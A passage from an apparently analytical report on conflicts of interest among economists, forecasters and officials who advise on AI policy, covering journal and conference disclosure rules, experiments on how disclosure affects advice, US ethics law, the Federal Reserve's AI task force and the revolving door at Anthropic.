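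The money would need to come without conditions, ideally as an endowment, so that a donor could not withdraw it after an unwelcome forecast. Gonzalez thinks computing power keeps academics in industry, and the money would not supply that, but forecasters need much less of it than people who build models. An endowed salary with prizes for accuracy is therefore probably the best of these remedies for forecasters. A cooling-off period is worth its drawbacks only for evaluators, who have the closest dealings with particular developers.

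## Disclosure in papers, articles and think tanks

Endowed posts for AI forecasters and cooling-off periods for evaluators are still only proposals. For now, readers depend mostly on disclosure, which means writers and speakers telling their audience about interests that could affect what they say. Journals, conferences, universities and regulators have disclosure rules, but the strictest cover academic papers, which are not where most people learn about AI.

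### Journals and conferences

Authors who submit a paper to a scientific journal fill in a competing-interests form, and the journal prints the answers with the article. The forms cover the previous three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). An economist who leaves an AI developer in January 2027 and submits a paper in July 2030 would have to disclose the old job to PNAS or Science but not to Nature. Editors generally take the answers on trust. An author who leaves something out risks a correction or, in a serious case, a retraction.

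Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires a *Funding Transparency Statement* with accepted papers. In it, authors must list outside support for the work and any financial relationship from the previous 36 months that could seem to have influenced it, whatever the amount. Sabbaticals, part-time jobs, honoraria, gifts of computing and money promised but not yet paid all count. A researcher who has accepted a developer's job offer would apparently have to declare it. Authors need not declare an employer that they already list as their main affiliation. So a professor who is on leave at a developer but lists the university first has to declare the developer.

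The other system is meant to keep conflicted reviewers away from papers. Authors and reviewers have public profiles listing their employers from the last three years, including sabbaticals and one-day-a-week consulting, and reviewers cannot see papers by people who share an employer with them. NeurIPS (2026) can reject a paper unread if an author's profile is out of date. Recent co-authors also count as conflicts, unless they wrote only a perspective piece together. A professor who has just written a policy essay with an OpenAI employee can therefore review that employee's next paper.

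### The economists' rules

The American Economic Association (AEA) has had a stricter rule since January 2012, announced in *American Economic Association Adopts Extensions to Principles for Author Disclosure* (2012). Under the AEA's *Disclosure Policy*, each author must name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Authors must also disclose relevant board seats, paid or unpaid, and the interests of partners and close relatives. The AEA can withdraw its acceptance of a paper, attach a notice to a published one, and refer the author to its executive committee.

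Two provisions of the AEA's disclosure policy are especially relevant to AI research. Authors must disclose in-kind support, including access to data, and must say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. Its *Disclosure Examples* apply the review rule even to a data owner who only wants to check for confidential information. An economist who used Anthropic's private records of how people use Claude would therefore have to disclose the access and any review, even if the company did not pay them. Readers would still not know whether Anthropic had stopped other papers from circulating.

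When authors are unsure whether to disclose a tie, the AEA suggests they imagine a journalist, colleague or administrator discovering it later, and disclose it if they, their institution or a reasonable person would be embarrassed. In one example, the AEA encourages an economist to mention a job at an oil company that ended ten years earlier, well outside the formal limit. For shares, it only encourages authors to disclose a direct holding of more than $10,000 in a sector they write about, although a former employee's shares in an AI developer could easily be worth more to them than any consulting fee.

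The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) circulates many economists' papers before journals publish them. Its submission site asks every co-author to list relevant and material financial relationships, and the answers appear online with the paper, according to NBER (2020). NBER (2026) also expects its affiliates to disclose "other relationships" that people could see as bearing on their findings. That should cover an unpaid position like the seat Anton Korinek held on Anthropic's advisory council in 2025.

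The threshold is lower for research that the NBER itself manages. NBER (2020) treats an interest in a listed company as significant if a year's pay plus the current value of any equity exceeds $5,000. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, 61 shares would be enough. The NBER explains that its policy follows a US federal rule for health research. Under that rule any equity in a private company counts, so a single OpenAI share would qualify. Researchers at first state only whether their total from each company is above or below $5,000 (NBER 2025), so the NBER cannot tell a $6,000 interest from a $6 million one at that stage.

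### Universities, think tanks and the FTC

University rules mainly protect the university. Professors report outside work and financial interests to a dean or a compliance office, and readers see few of these reports. Universities that receive federal health research grants must tell anyone who asks about significant conflicts of interest among the senior people on those grants. An economist on leave at an AI developer will rarely have such a grant and may be exempt from reporting outside work, as at Iowa.

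American think tanks set their own disclosure rules. Most are charities, which file an annual tax return that lists their directors and best-paid staff and states whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, which the law does not require. Non-resident fellows seldom appear on the return, and the public version usually omits donors' names.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising, and its endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, cover employees who recommend their employer's products. If readers would not expect the connection, and it could affect how much weight they give the recommendation, the employee must disclose it clearly. FTC staff advise doing so in the post itself, because many readers never look at a profile page. The guides are not binding, but the FTC can bring a case for deceptive advertising against the employee or the company. An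 Anthropic engineer who praises Claude on X without mentioning the job could face such a case, but an Anthropic policy writer who praises a bill that would help the company probably could not, because a bill is not a product.

| Where the rule applies | Who must disclose | What they disclose | Who sees it | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals | Authors | Competing interests from the past three to five years | Readers | Correction or retraction |
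| NeurIPS papers | Authors of accepted papers | Funding and financial ties from the past 36 months, any amount | Readers | Required in the final version |
| NeurIPS reviewing | Authors and reviewers | Employers and co-authors from the past three years | Organisers; mostly public | Rejection without review; sanctions |
| AEA journals | Each author | $10,000 or more over three years, data access, review rights, board seats | Referees and readers | Withdrawn acceptance, public notice, executive committee |
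| NBER working papers | Each co-author | Relevant and material financial relationships | Readers | Prompt at submission |
| Research managed by the NBER | Investigators | Pay and equity above $5,000 | The NBER | Internal review |
| Universities | Faculty, with exceptions for leave | Outside work and financial interests | The university | Discipline by the employer |
| Think tanks | Whoever the think tank decides | Whatever the think tank decides | Varies | The think tank's management |
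| Product recommendations | Employees of the seller | The job | Consumers | FTC action |
| Newsletters, podcasts, X posts and forecasts that recommend no product | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |

### The unregulated part

An economist on leave to work at an AI developer might discuss AI and jobs in a journal article, a newsletter post, a podcast interview and a dated forecast, all in the same year. Only the journal article has to include a disclosure, although the other three will probably reach more legislators and reach them sooner.

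The American Economic Association urges its members and other economists to apply its disclosure principles to opinion articles, newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony. The Western Economic Association International makes a similar request in its *Disclosure Policy*, which adds working papers and conference talks. Neither list includes newsletters, podcasts or social media, and neither association sets a penalty for ignoring the request.

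Disclosure rules cover AI forecasters less well, because most are not economists and have no professional association urging them to disclose. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project discloses its tie to an AI venture fund voluntarily. A forecaster could take consulting fees from a developer and publish a timeline that suits the developer, without disclosing the fees or the client, and break no disclosure rule in the table. A confidentiality agreement might even forbid disclosing them. The AEA's rule for such cases would also work for forecasts. It requires authors who have agreed to confidentiality to say so and to disclose as much as the agreement allows.

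A disclaimer that names the writer's employer, like Dean Ball's, does not show whether the writer holds equity or how much. A newsletter writer could come close to meeting the AEA's standard in two sentences that state the employer, any shares held, and whether anyone else could review the text.

### Ball's two affiliations

Before he joined OpenAI, Ball was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, Graves and Bodach (2026), who run FAI, announced that he would stay on as a non-resident senior fellow, calling the change "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". The announcement does not mention whether FAI pays him, how he must describe himself when he writes for it, or any recusal from decisions in which he has an interest.

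Ball has not hidden either role, and the announcement names both. But other people often choose which of his two titles an audience sees. A newspaper could accurately credit an article on open-weight models to "a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation" and leave out the more important fact, that he works for OpenAI. Ball would have to disclose his OpenAI salary if he submitted a paper to an AEA journal, but no comparable rule binds a newspaper's opinion editor, a conference organiser or a podcast host.

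The fellowship also affects FAI's other scholars, who write about laws that could help or hurt OpenAI and now have a colleague who works there. Graves and Bodach said they were proud to keep working alongside him. Readers of FAI's next paper on AI regulation cannot tell whether he suggested the subject or commented on a draft. FAI could easily deal with most of this by requiring him to give both titles whenever he writes or speaks as a fellow, and by stating that he takes no part in its work on rules that affect OpenAI.

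### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". It warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for research and new institutions to steer it. Korinek organised the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI for METR.

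The organisers disclosed Korinek's position properly. The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), describes him as a professor at the University of Virginia "currently on leave at Anthropic", and two days later his university gave both affiliations as well, according to Buie-Moltz. News reports were less consistent:

- CNA's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*, a Reuters story, quoted Korinek as a Virginia professor and then said that he had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March.
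- Fortune's report, *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), called him a University of Virginia economics professor and did not mention his job at Anthropic. It also gave him a quotation about driving in the fog that the press release attributes to Cunningham.
- KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, did not name him. It credited the letter to Stanford's lab and mentioned that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed.
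- CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called him a member of Anthropic's advisory council. This was his unpaid role from 2025, so it greatly understated the connection.

Only one of these four reports mentioned that an Anthropic employee had helped organise the statement. Fortune did say that the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI had signed it, but signing a statement gives someone much less influence than helping to organise it. No rule required any of the four to say more.

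The omission probably did little harm in this case. Signatories such as Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who has been sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity, can form their own views without an Anthropic employee's help. A reader might still wonder why the text calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but includes no tax, limit or delay that would cost a developer money. Organisers with no ties to industry might have written the same thing, since it is much easier to get 200 economists to sign a vague text.

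### How many ties go undisclosed

The best evidence on whether researchers fill in disclosure forms properly comes from the field of social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected 295 social media papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals, and searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted jobs, funding and collaborations with company employees that fell within the journal's disclosure period.

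They found that 49% of the papers, about 145, had industry ties. Only 13% of the papers declared a competing interest, and only 20% mentioned a link to industry anywhere, including in the acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that the mix of industry ties was similar whether or not authors had disclosed them. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and some scientists may not regard an old paper with a Google employee as a competing interest. But if that explained the missing disclosures, authors would have disclosed funding and jobs much more reliably than collaborations. Authors with longer relationships with industry were not clearly more likely to disclose them, and disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

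Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34% had industry ties, and no published paper disclosed an editor's tie. About 30% of the 82 referees who had agreed to let the journals name them also had ties. Assuming that anonymous referees are similar, the study estimates that industry had some connection with the writing or assessment of about 80% of the papers. That estimate is less certain than the 49% figure because it depends on a small group of volunteers.

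The true figure is probably higher than 49%. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that the public records they had used for authors covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Those records also miss share ownership and most consulting, which matter a good deal with AI developers.

The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a company tie. Ties were unusually common in papers on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms work. As with Ball's views, it is hard to separate influence from selection. Nobody can repeat this study on newsletters or forecasts, because their writers don't fill in disclosure forms that could be checked for false declarations.

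### What disclosure does to advisers

Even perfect disclosure might not solve the problem. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes their experiment in detail.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University, and the task was to guess the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Listeners earned more for guessing accurately. Some advisers also earned more when their listener was accurate, but the rest earned more the further the listener's guess rose above the true value. In half of the groups with these conflicted advisers, a prominent note disclosed the incentive to listeners.

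| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the note disclosed their conflict, advisers raised their advice by another $4. The gap between their advice and their listeners' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so listeners corrected for less than two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Others may exaggerate on purpose because they expect listeners to discount their advice.

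The evidence for the effect on advisers is stronger than the evidence for the effect on listeners. The increases in advisers' estimates and listeners' errors were both statistically significant. The fall in listeners' earnings narrowly missed significance, and the increase in how much they discounted the advice was not significant either. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved listeners closer to the truth. After disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, although their individual guesses were the furthest off.

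A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices, gave both sides better information and kept each adviser with the same listener for four rounds. Advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. The main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, also used house prices. Sunita Sah, a psychologist at Cornell, repeated it in 2019, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed listeners' guesses, but the two sets of results together showed that disclosure left listeners financially worse off. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online register of replications, counts Sah's study as a successful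 replication.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias because listeners received feedback, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with advisers who had strong professional norms. They object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot or punish. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. In another, listeners who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded. Real advisers usually have an excuse for bad advice, and many are biased without knowing it.

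On this point, AI forecasting looks much more like the coin-jar experiments than the hopeful ones. If a developer's forecaster predicts AGI in 2029 when the evidence equally supports 2034, the forecast is not plainly a lie, and nobody can punish the mistake for years. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and found that compulsory disclosure can make things worse even when advisers care about their reputations. They also suggest that disclosure rules may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition offers some protection in AI policy, where Ball's critics quickly offered other advice.

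Professional norms may determine whether disclosure improves or worsens advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that disclosure reminded advisers of their profession's norms, so it improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was self-interest. An economist at an AI developer can draw on the norms of both the profession and the company. If Cunningham was right that OpenAI wanted his team to act partly as advocates, disclosure would be more likely to worsen advice there than in a university department.

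### What disclosure does to readers

Sah also describes experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but followed the advice more. On a ferry from Long Island, a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the ticket. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it. Passengers did not want to imply that he was biased or to cost him the bonus.

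A congressional aide meeting a developer's economist in person may feel pressure to follow the economist's advice once the economist discloses the conflict, while someone reading a newsletter alone feels little of that pressure. In an experiment with dice, 84% of people followed biased advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, against 52% when they learned of it from somebody else. Event organisers and committee clerks therefore have good reason to state a speaker's interests themselves instead of leaving it to the speaker.

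A more relevant danger for newsletters is that a disclosure can make the writer seem more expert. In another of Sah's studies, young adults read a blogger's favourable post about a flat-hunting website. Those who saw a bold notice that the website had paid for the post trusted the blogger more and were more likely to follow the advice, though fewer than half remembered the notice. The effect weakened when people had to stop and write down their thoughts about the notice. The title "Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI" discloses a conflict of interest, but many readers will take it mainly as a sign that the writer is well informed.

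People say they trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest. In Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*, a team that included the economist Luigi Zingales asked economists and about 1,500 Americans to rate findings before and after learning of a conflict. Trust fell by 30% on average. Conflicts over career advancement, such as a nomination to a company's board, reduced it by 36%, compared with 27% for money in general, yet no disclosure form asks researchers which employers they hope to join. Readers also adjusted poorly for the size of a payment. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%.

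These were hypothetical papers by strangers, and people seem more forgiving of someone they already rely on. In a trial of about 1,900 patients that Sah helped run at the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital wrote to some of them before their appointments to disclose their doctor's financial ties to industry, which were worth at least $20,000. Patients who were sent the letter trusted their doctors as much as those who weren't, and were no more likely to miss appointments, though 57% of them knew about the ties afterwards. Long-standing subscribers to a newsletter may well react to its author's new job in the same way.

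In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with real stakes and found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest became more likely to avoid it when they could. A salaried employee cannot avoid the conflict without resigning, but an academic can refuse a consulting fee or, like Korinek in 2025, sit on a developer's council unpaid. A disclosure rule for newsletters and forecasts would therefore probably do more to keep researchers independent than to help readers judge those who have already joined a developer.

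Medicine has dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer than AI policy has, and Graham et al. (2025) still see a need there to evaluate remedies other than disclosure. Zingales's team proposes one for economics. Journals would require authors to publish their agreements with whoever supplied the data, and would reject any paper that the data owner had the right to review for anything beyond confidentiality. Economists who use a developer's data would then have a reason to refuse such terms, and a developer that wanted its findings in a leading journal would have a reason to stop asking for them. But the developer could still keep the data to itself, or publish on its own website, where the journal's rules do not apply.

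## Conflict rules for government advisers and oversight bodies

A disclosure rule lets people with a conflict of interest keep their jobs and leaves their audience to allow for the conflict. The coin-jar and house-price experiments suggest that audiences do this badly, so public bodies have stronger measures. An eligibility limit keeps a conflicted person off the body. Recusal means taking no part in a decision in which one has an interest, and divestment means selling the asset that creates the interest. A waiver is written permission to go ahead despite the conflict.

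Recusal is the mildest of these. It works for an official who owns shares in a steelmaker and can hand the occasional steel case to a colleague. But when a government asks an AI developer's employee to advise on AI, the conflict touches almost every question, so recusal would leave the adviser with almost nothing to do. The government therefore usually has to exclude such specialists, make them give up the outside interest, or accept the conflict.

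### Acting in one's own interest

The main US provision, section 208 of the federal criminal code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009), forbids federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating about a job. Offenders face up to a year in prison, or five years if they broke the law wilfully.

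An official who starts talking to OpenAI about a job must stop working on cases that affect the company, even if they own no shares and never take the job. The rule doesn't apply to an official who only hopes for an offer.

Federal ethics regulations let officials work on matters that affect listed companies in which they have small holdings. The limit is $15,000 for a case that involves the company directly and $25,000 for a rule that affects a whole industry. At Anthropic's closing share price of $126 on 4 December, an official could hold 198 shares and still work on a rule for all AI developers. The exemption does not cover holdings in private companies such as OpenAI.

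Officials with larger interests can ask for a waiver. To grant one, the person who appointed them must decide in advance, in writing, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect their work. Anyone may ask the agency for a copy of the waiver.

The alternative is to sell the investments that create the conflict. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, had to divest about $100 million of investments, according to *Elizabeth Warren blasts Kevin Warsh, saying he ‘seems to invite corruption’* (Mena, 2026). Full-time US officials who sell to comply with ethics rules can usually postpone the capital gains tax. Part-time advisers cannot, and selling their shares would not end their conflict if they kept an outside job with the same company.

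### Part-time advisers

Under US law, a person who works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, paid or unpaid, is a special government employee. Section 208 covers special government employees but not representatives, who are people an agency invites to speak for an outside group. A union official on a trade committee is one example. A representative openly takes the group's side, whereas an independent expert is supposed to give the government their own best judgment.

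Many part-time advisers sit on committees governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, where the conflict rules are looser. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers*, an agency can grant a waiver if it certifies that its need for the adviser's services outweighs the potential conflict. The official granting the waiver does not have to find that the conflict is small.

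A standing exemption also lets committee members work on industry-wide matters that affect their employer only as one company among many. It covers their interest as employees, but not any stock they own in the employer. An Anthropic economist on a cash salary could therefore advise such a committee on a rule for all AI developers, while a colleague with $2 million in shares would need a waiver. Scholl makes the same distinction in proposing to pay risk evaluators in cash.

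The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes agencies balance the points of view on a committee and hold most meetings in public. It is stricter about committees of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Nobody with a relevant conflict may join one unless the Academies promptly disclose the conflict and find that it is unavoidable. This rule is a good test of the argument that expertise is scarce, because the Academies must look for someone without a conflict before they appoint someone with one.

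### Chad Jones and the Federal Reserve

On 9 July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) named the outside leaders of five task forces that will report to its rate-setting committee. The task force on productivity and jobs will assess the economic effects of AI and other new technologies. Its leaders are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Asha Sharma, the Microsoft executive who runs Xbox; and Jones, whom the announcement describes as a Stanford professor "currently on leave at Anthropic". The announcement lists a current company job for only four of the fifteen leaders, and three of those four lead this task force.

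The announcement says the task forces will "operate independently", but neither it nor the Federal Reserve (2026) overview of the task forces contains any rule about conflicts of interest, shareholdings or recusal. Anthropic calls Jones an independent expert in that role. Under US ethics law, that is a reason to apply the conflict rules, because the advisers who are exempt are those serving as representatives.

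Those rules probably still do not apply to him. Section 208 would apply only if he counted as a government employee, and the announcement calls the leaders "external advisers" without giving their legal status. Even if he were an employee, the section covers only particular matters, and the regulations exclude broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people, as interest rates do. The U.S. Code also exempts the Federal Reserve from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the Act does not require the Fed to balance the membership or open the meetings. The Fed has its own policy on investments and trading, but wrote it for committee participants and its own staff.

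The legal distinction between particular matters and broad policy makes less sense for someone who holds shares in an AI developer. A common formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and its profit growth rate. If lower interest rates reduce that gap from 4% to 3.75%, the company's value rises by 6.7%, and an employee with $2 million in shares would gain about $133,000. The Fed's announcement does not mention whether Jones holds Anthropic equity.

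The task force's findings could plausibly influence interest rates. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without raising inflation, which might allow lower rates, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, an Associated Press story published by WOKV. Many of his colleagues say building data centres is pushing prices up. A developer would prefer the Fed to adopt Warsh's view.

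Warsh defended his choices before the Senate Banking Committee on 15 July. FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) reported his statement that he and eighteen colleagues would make the decisions and had only outsourced "a bunch of thinking". He also praised Jones's research on how technology shocks help and harm workers. Jones's record is a strong point in his favour. The argument about who makes the decisions is weaker, because section 208 covers "the rendering of advice" as well as decisions. Congress would have had no reason to include advice if advisers could do no harm.

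At the same hearing, Senator Raphael Warnock asked whether the task force would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic, meaning Jones. That was true, but it left out Jones's more relevant job, just as calling Dean Ball a think-tank fellow leaves out his.

Warnock and five other Democratic senators wrote to Warsh on 12 August. In their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), they pointed out that all three leaders had "direct financial ties to the AI industry" and asked him to add people who had none and who represented workers. Warsh had said in July that he wanted each panel to have its own "family fight", and the senators answered that a group whose members had the same financial ties could not produce one.

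They overstated this, since people who work in AI disagree strongly about jobs and much else. But Andreessen, Sharma and Jones all work for organisations that gain if AI spreads quickly, and no one in the group has the opposite interest. A Fed spokesperson said in late August that the Fed planned to reply, according to FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*.

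The best argument for appointing Jones is that very few economists know the subject as well as he does. Under the National Academies' test, the Fed would have had to show that it could not find a qualified person without a conflict. That would have been difficult, because most signatories of the "We Must Act Now" statement, published four days after the Fed's announcement, did not work for a developer. But few of them had published as much as Jones on how new ideas drive growth, so he may still have been the best choice on expertise alone.

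The Fed could have used Jones's expertise without making him a leader of the task force. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances cause cancer, lets experts with conflicts attend its meetings as invited specialists, who answer questions but take no part in the evaluation. Jones could have given the task force his models and data on the same terms, and economists with no stake in AI could have written the findings. Adding a workers' representative, as the senators asked, would make the group more balanced but would not change Jones's conflict.

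The task force held a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, where Warsh spoke more about the risks of AI than he had in earlier speeches. He mentioned widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappointed, but not inflation. Anthropic began selling shares to the public three days later. The speech is some evidence that the task force has not made the Fed more complacent about AI, though Warsh may have reached those views without its help.

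### The European and UN panels

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to support the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can alert the office to models that pose serious risks. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which excludes people in Jones's position. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and the office must have procedures for preventing and managing conflicts.

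Korinek, Imas and Jones would all have to leave the AI developers they work for before they could join. Someone who has left but still holds shares is a harder case, because they still gain when the developer does well. A strict reading of independence would exclude them until they sold their shares.

Article 67 of the Act lets developers take part through a separate advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and academics. The EU therefore hears interested parties in one body and takes independent scientific advice from another, while the Fed's task force does both.

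The UN relies more on disclosure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution bars employees of the UN system from membership, but not employees of AI developers.

Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. According to Byline Times, which published the investigation, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under the National Academies committee's definition, such conflicts can exist even if they did not change the panel's findings.

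None of these rules handles ties through donors well. Suppose a foundation pays a third of a researcher's salary, and its founder owns a large stake in Anthropic. Section 208 counts the interests of employers and business partners, but not those of donors. The European rule concerns independence from providers, and a foundation is not a provider. The UN's disclosure duty is broad enough to include the grant, but disclosure does not by itself remove the researcher from a discussion.

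The tie is also weaker than a salary from the developer, since the foundation may not care what the researcher writes about Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such a grant would rule out many of the people who study AI risk, because a few wealthy donors fund much of that research. A more proportionate rule would require members to name their funders publicly, and would bar anyone whose main funder has a large stake in a developer from drafting the passages about that company.

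| Body | Who may not serve | What a member with a conflict must do |
|---|---|---|
| US government, full-time officials | Nobody automatically | Step aside, sell the asset or obtain a waiver |
| US committees under the Advisory Committee Act | Nobody automatically | The same, with an easier waiver and an exemption for industry-wide matters |
| Federal Reserve task forces | Nobody, under the announced terms | The announced terms contain no rule |
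| EU scientific panel | Anyone not independent of AI providers | Declare interests publicly and follow the AI Office's procedures |
| UN scientific panel | UN employees | Disclose the conflict |

### Officials who go to work for developers

People also move in the other direction. Movement between a company and the bodies that assess or regulate it is called the revolving door, and section 207 of the US criminal code sets the main limits for federal officials who leave. According to a guide titled *18 U.S.C. § 207*, none of the section's seven restrictions stops anyone from taking a job with any employer. They limit what former officials may do for the new employer, mostly by restricting contact with the government on its behalf.

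A former official may never lobby the government for someone else on a specific case, such as a contract or lawsuit, that they worked on personally and substantially. If the case was only under their responsibility during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency about anything for one year, and the most senior, such as cabinet members, face a two-year ban. Part-time advisers are exempt from the one-year ban if they worked fewer than 60 days in their final year.

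Dean Ball's move to OpenAI shows how little the post-employment rules affect policy writers. His main work in the White House was the AI Action Plan, which is general policy and not a case involving particular parties, so he could lobby officials about it the day after he left. He left in August 2025 and started at OpenAI about eleven months later. If he had ranked as a senior official, the one-year ban on contacting his old office would have had about a month left. The ban would not have stopped him from advising OpenAI's executives on how White House officials think, which is much closer to the job he took.

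Presidents can go further by making appointees sign an ethics pledge. Joe Biden's pledge extended the ban on contacting a former agency to two years for senior appointees and barred them from helping others behind the scenes to make contacts they could not make themselves. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The federal government has reasons to keep these limits narrow. It needs people who understand AI, most of whom expect to work in the industry at some point, and a long ban would discourage them from entering government. Former officials can also improve a developer's conduct by explaining to its executives why a regulator is worried. But a policy writer who expects to join a developer may write rules with that job in mind, and section 207 applies only after the person leaves government. Section 208 applies earlier, but only once job talks begin and only to particular matters, so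 an official could discuss a post at OpenAI while drafting a broad national strategy that OpenAI would like.

### From Anthropic's trust to its management

Section 208 does not apply to a company's own overseers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Bernanke joined, elects most of the company's directors and advises its leaders on the risks of AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January. On 4 August he stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Reuters.

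Cuéllar therefore went directly from a body that chooses Amodei's overseers to a job reporting to her. A federal official in his position would have had to stop working on anything that affected Anthropic as soon as job talks began. Under that rule, he would have had to resign before the first conversation, because everything a trustee works on affects Anthropic. Reuters and the Harvard student newspaper covered his move, but neither reported when the talks started.

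There is a good case for hiring Cuéllar. He worked in Barack Obama's White House and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation. A 2025 study he co-led informed California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The company needed someone to repair its relations with a government that had blacklisted its technology and temporarily stopped it from selling its best models to foreigners. Few people know courts, diplomacy and AI regulation equally well. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open-minded towards the Trump administration, though Cass is a friend of his.

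Someone who has served the trust's mission may also defend that mission inside the company. A chief global affairs officer who believes in strict safety rules could persuade Anthropic to support laws that a conventional lobbyist would oppose.

The move is open to criticism even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong. The remaining trustees and outsiders have now seen that the company may offer a trustee a senior post. A trustee who would like such a post has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even when it proposes something the trust should oppose. The trust also lost one of its four members until Anthropic could find a successor.

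Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. Under US law, senior bank examiners may not take a paid job at a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave their post. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel* lists bank examiners among the few exceptions to the general approach, which restricts lobbying but not employment. Anthropic could apply the same rule to its trustees by promising not to employ them until a year after they leave the trust.

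A trustee, like an evaluator under a cooling-off rule, could still work for any other company. Under the promise, Anthropic would have had to do without Cuéllar until August 2027, at a time when it badly wanted him. The company would probably also find it easier to convince outsiders that the trust is independent, which is the main reason for having one.

### Christopher Stubbs and Harvard

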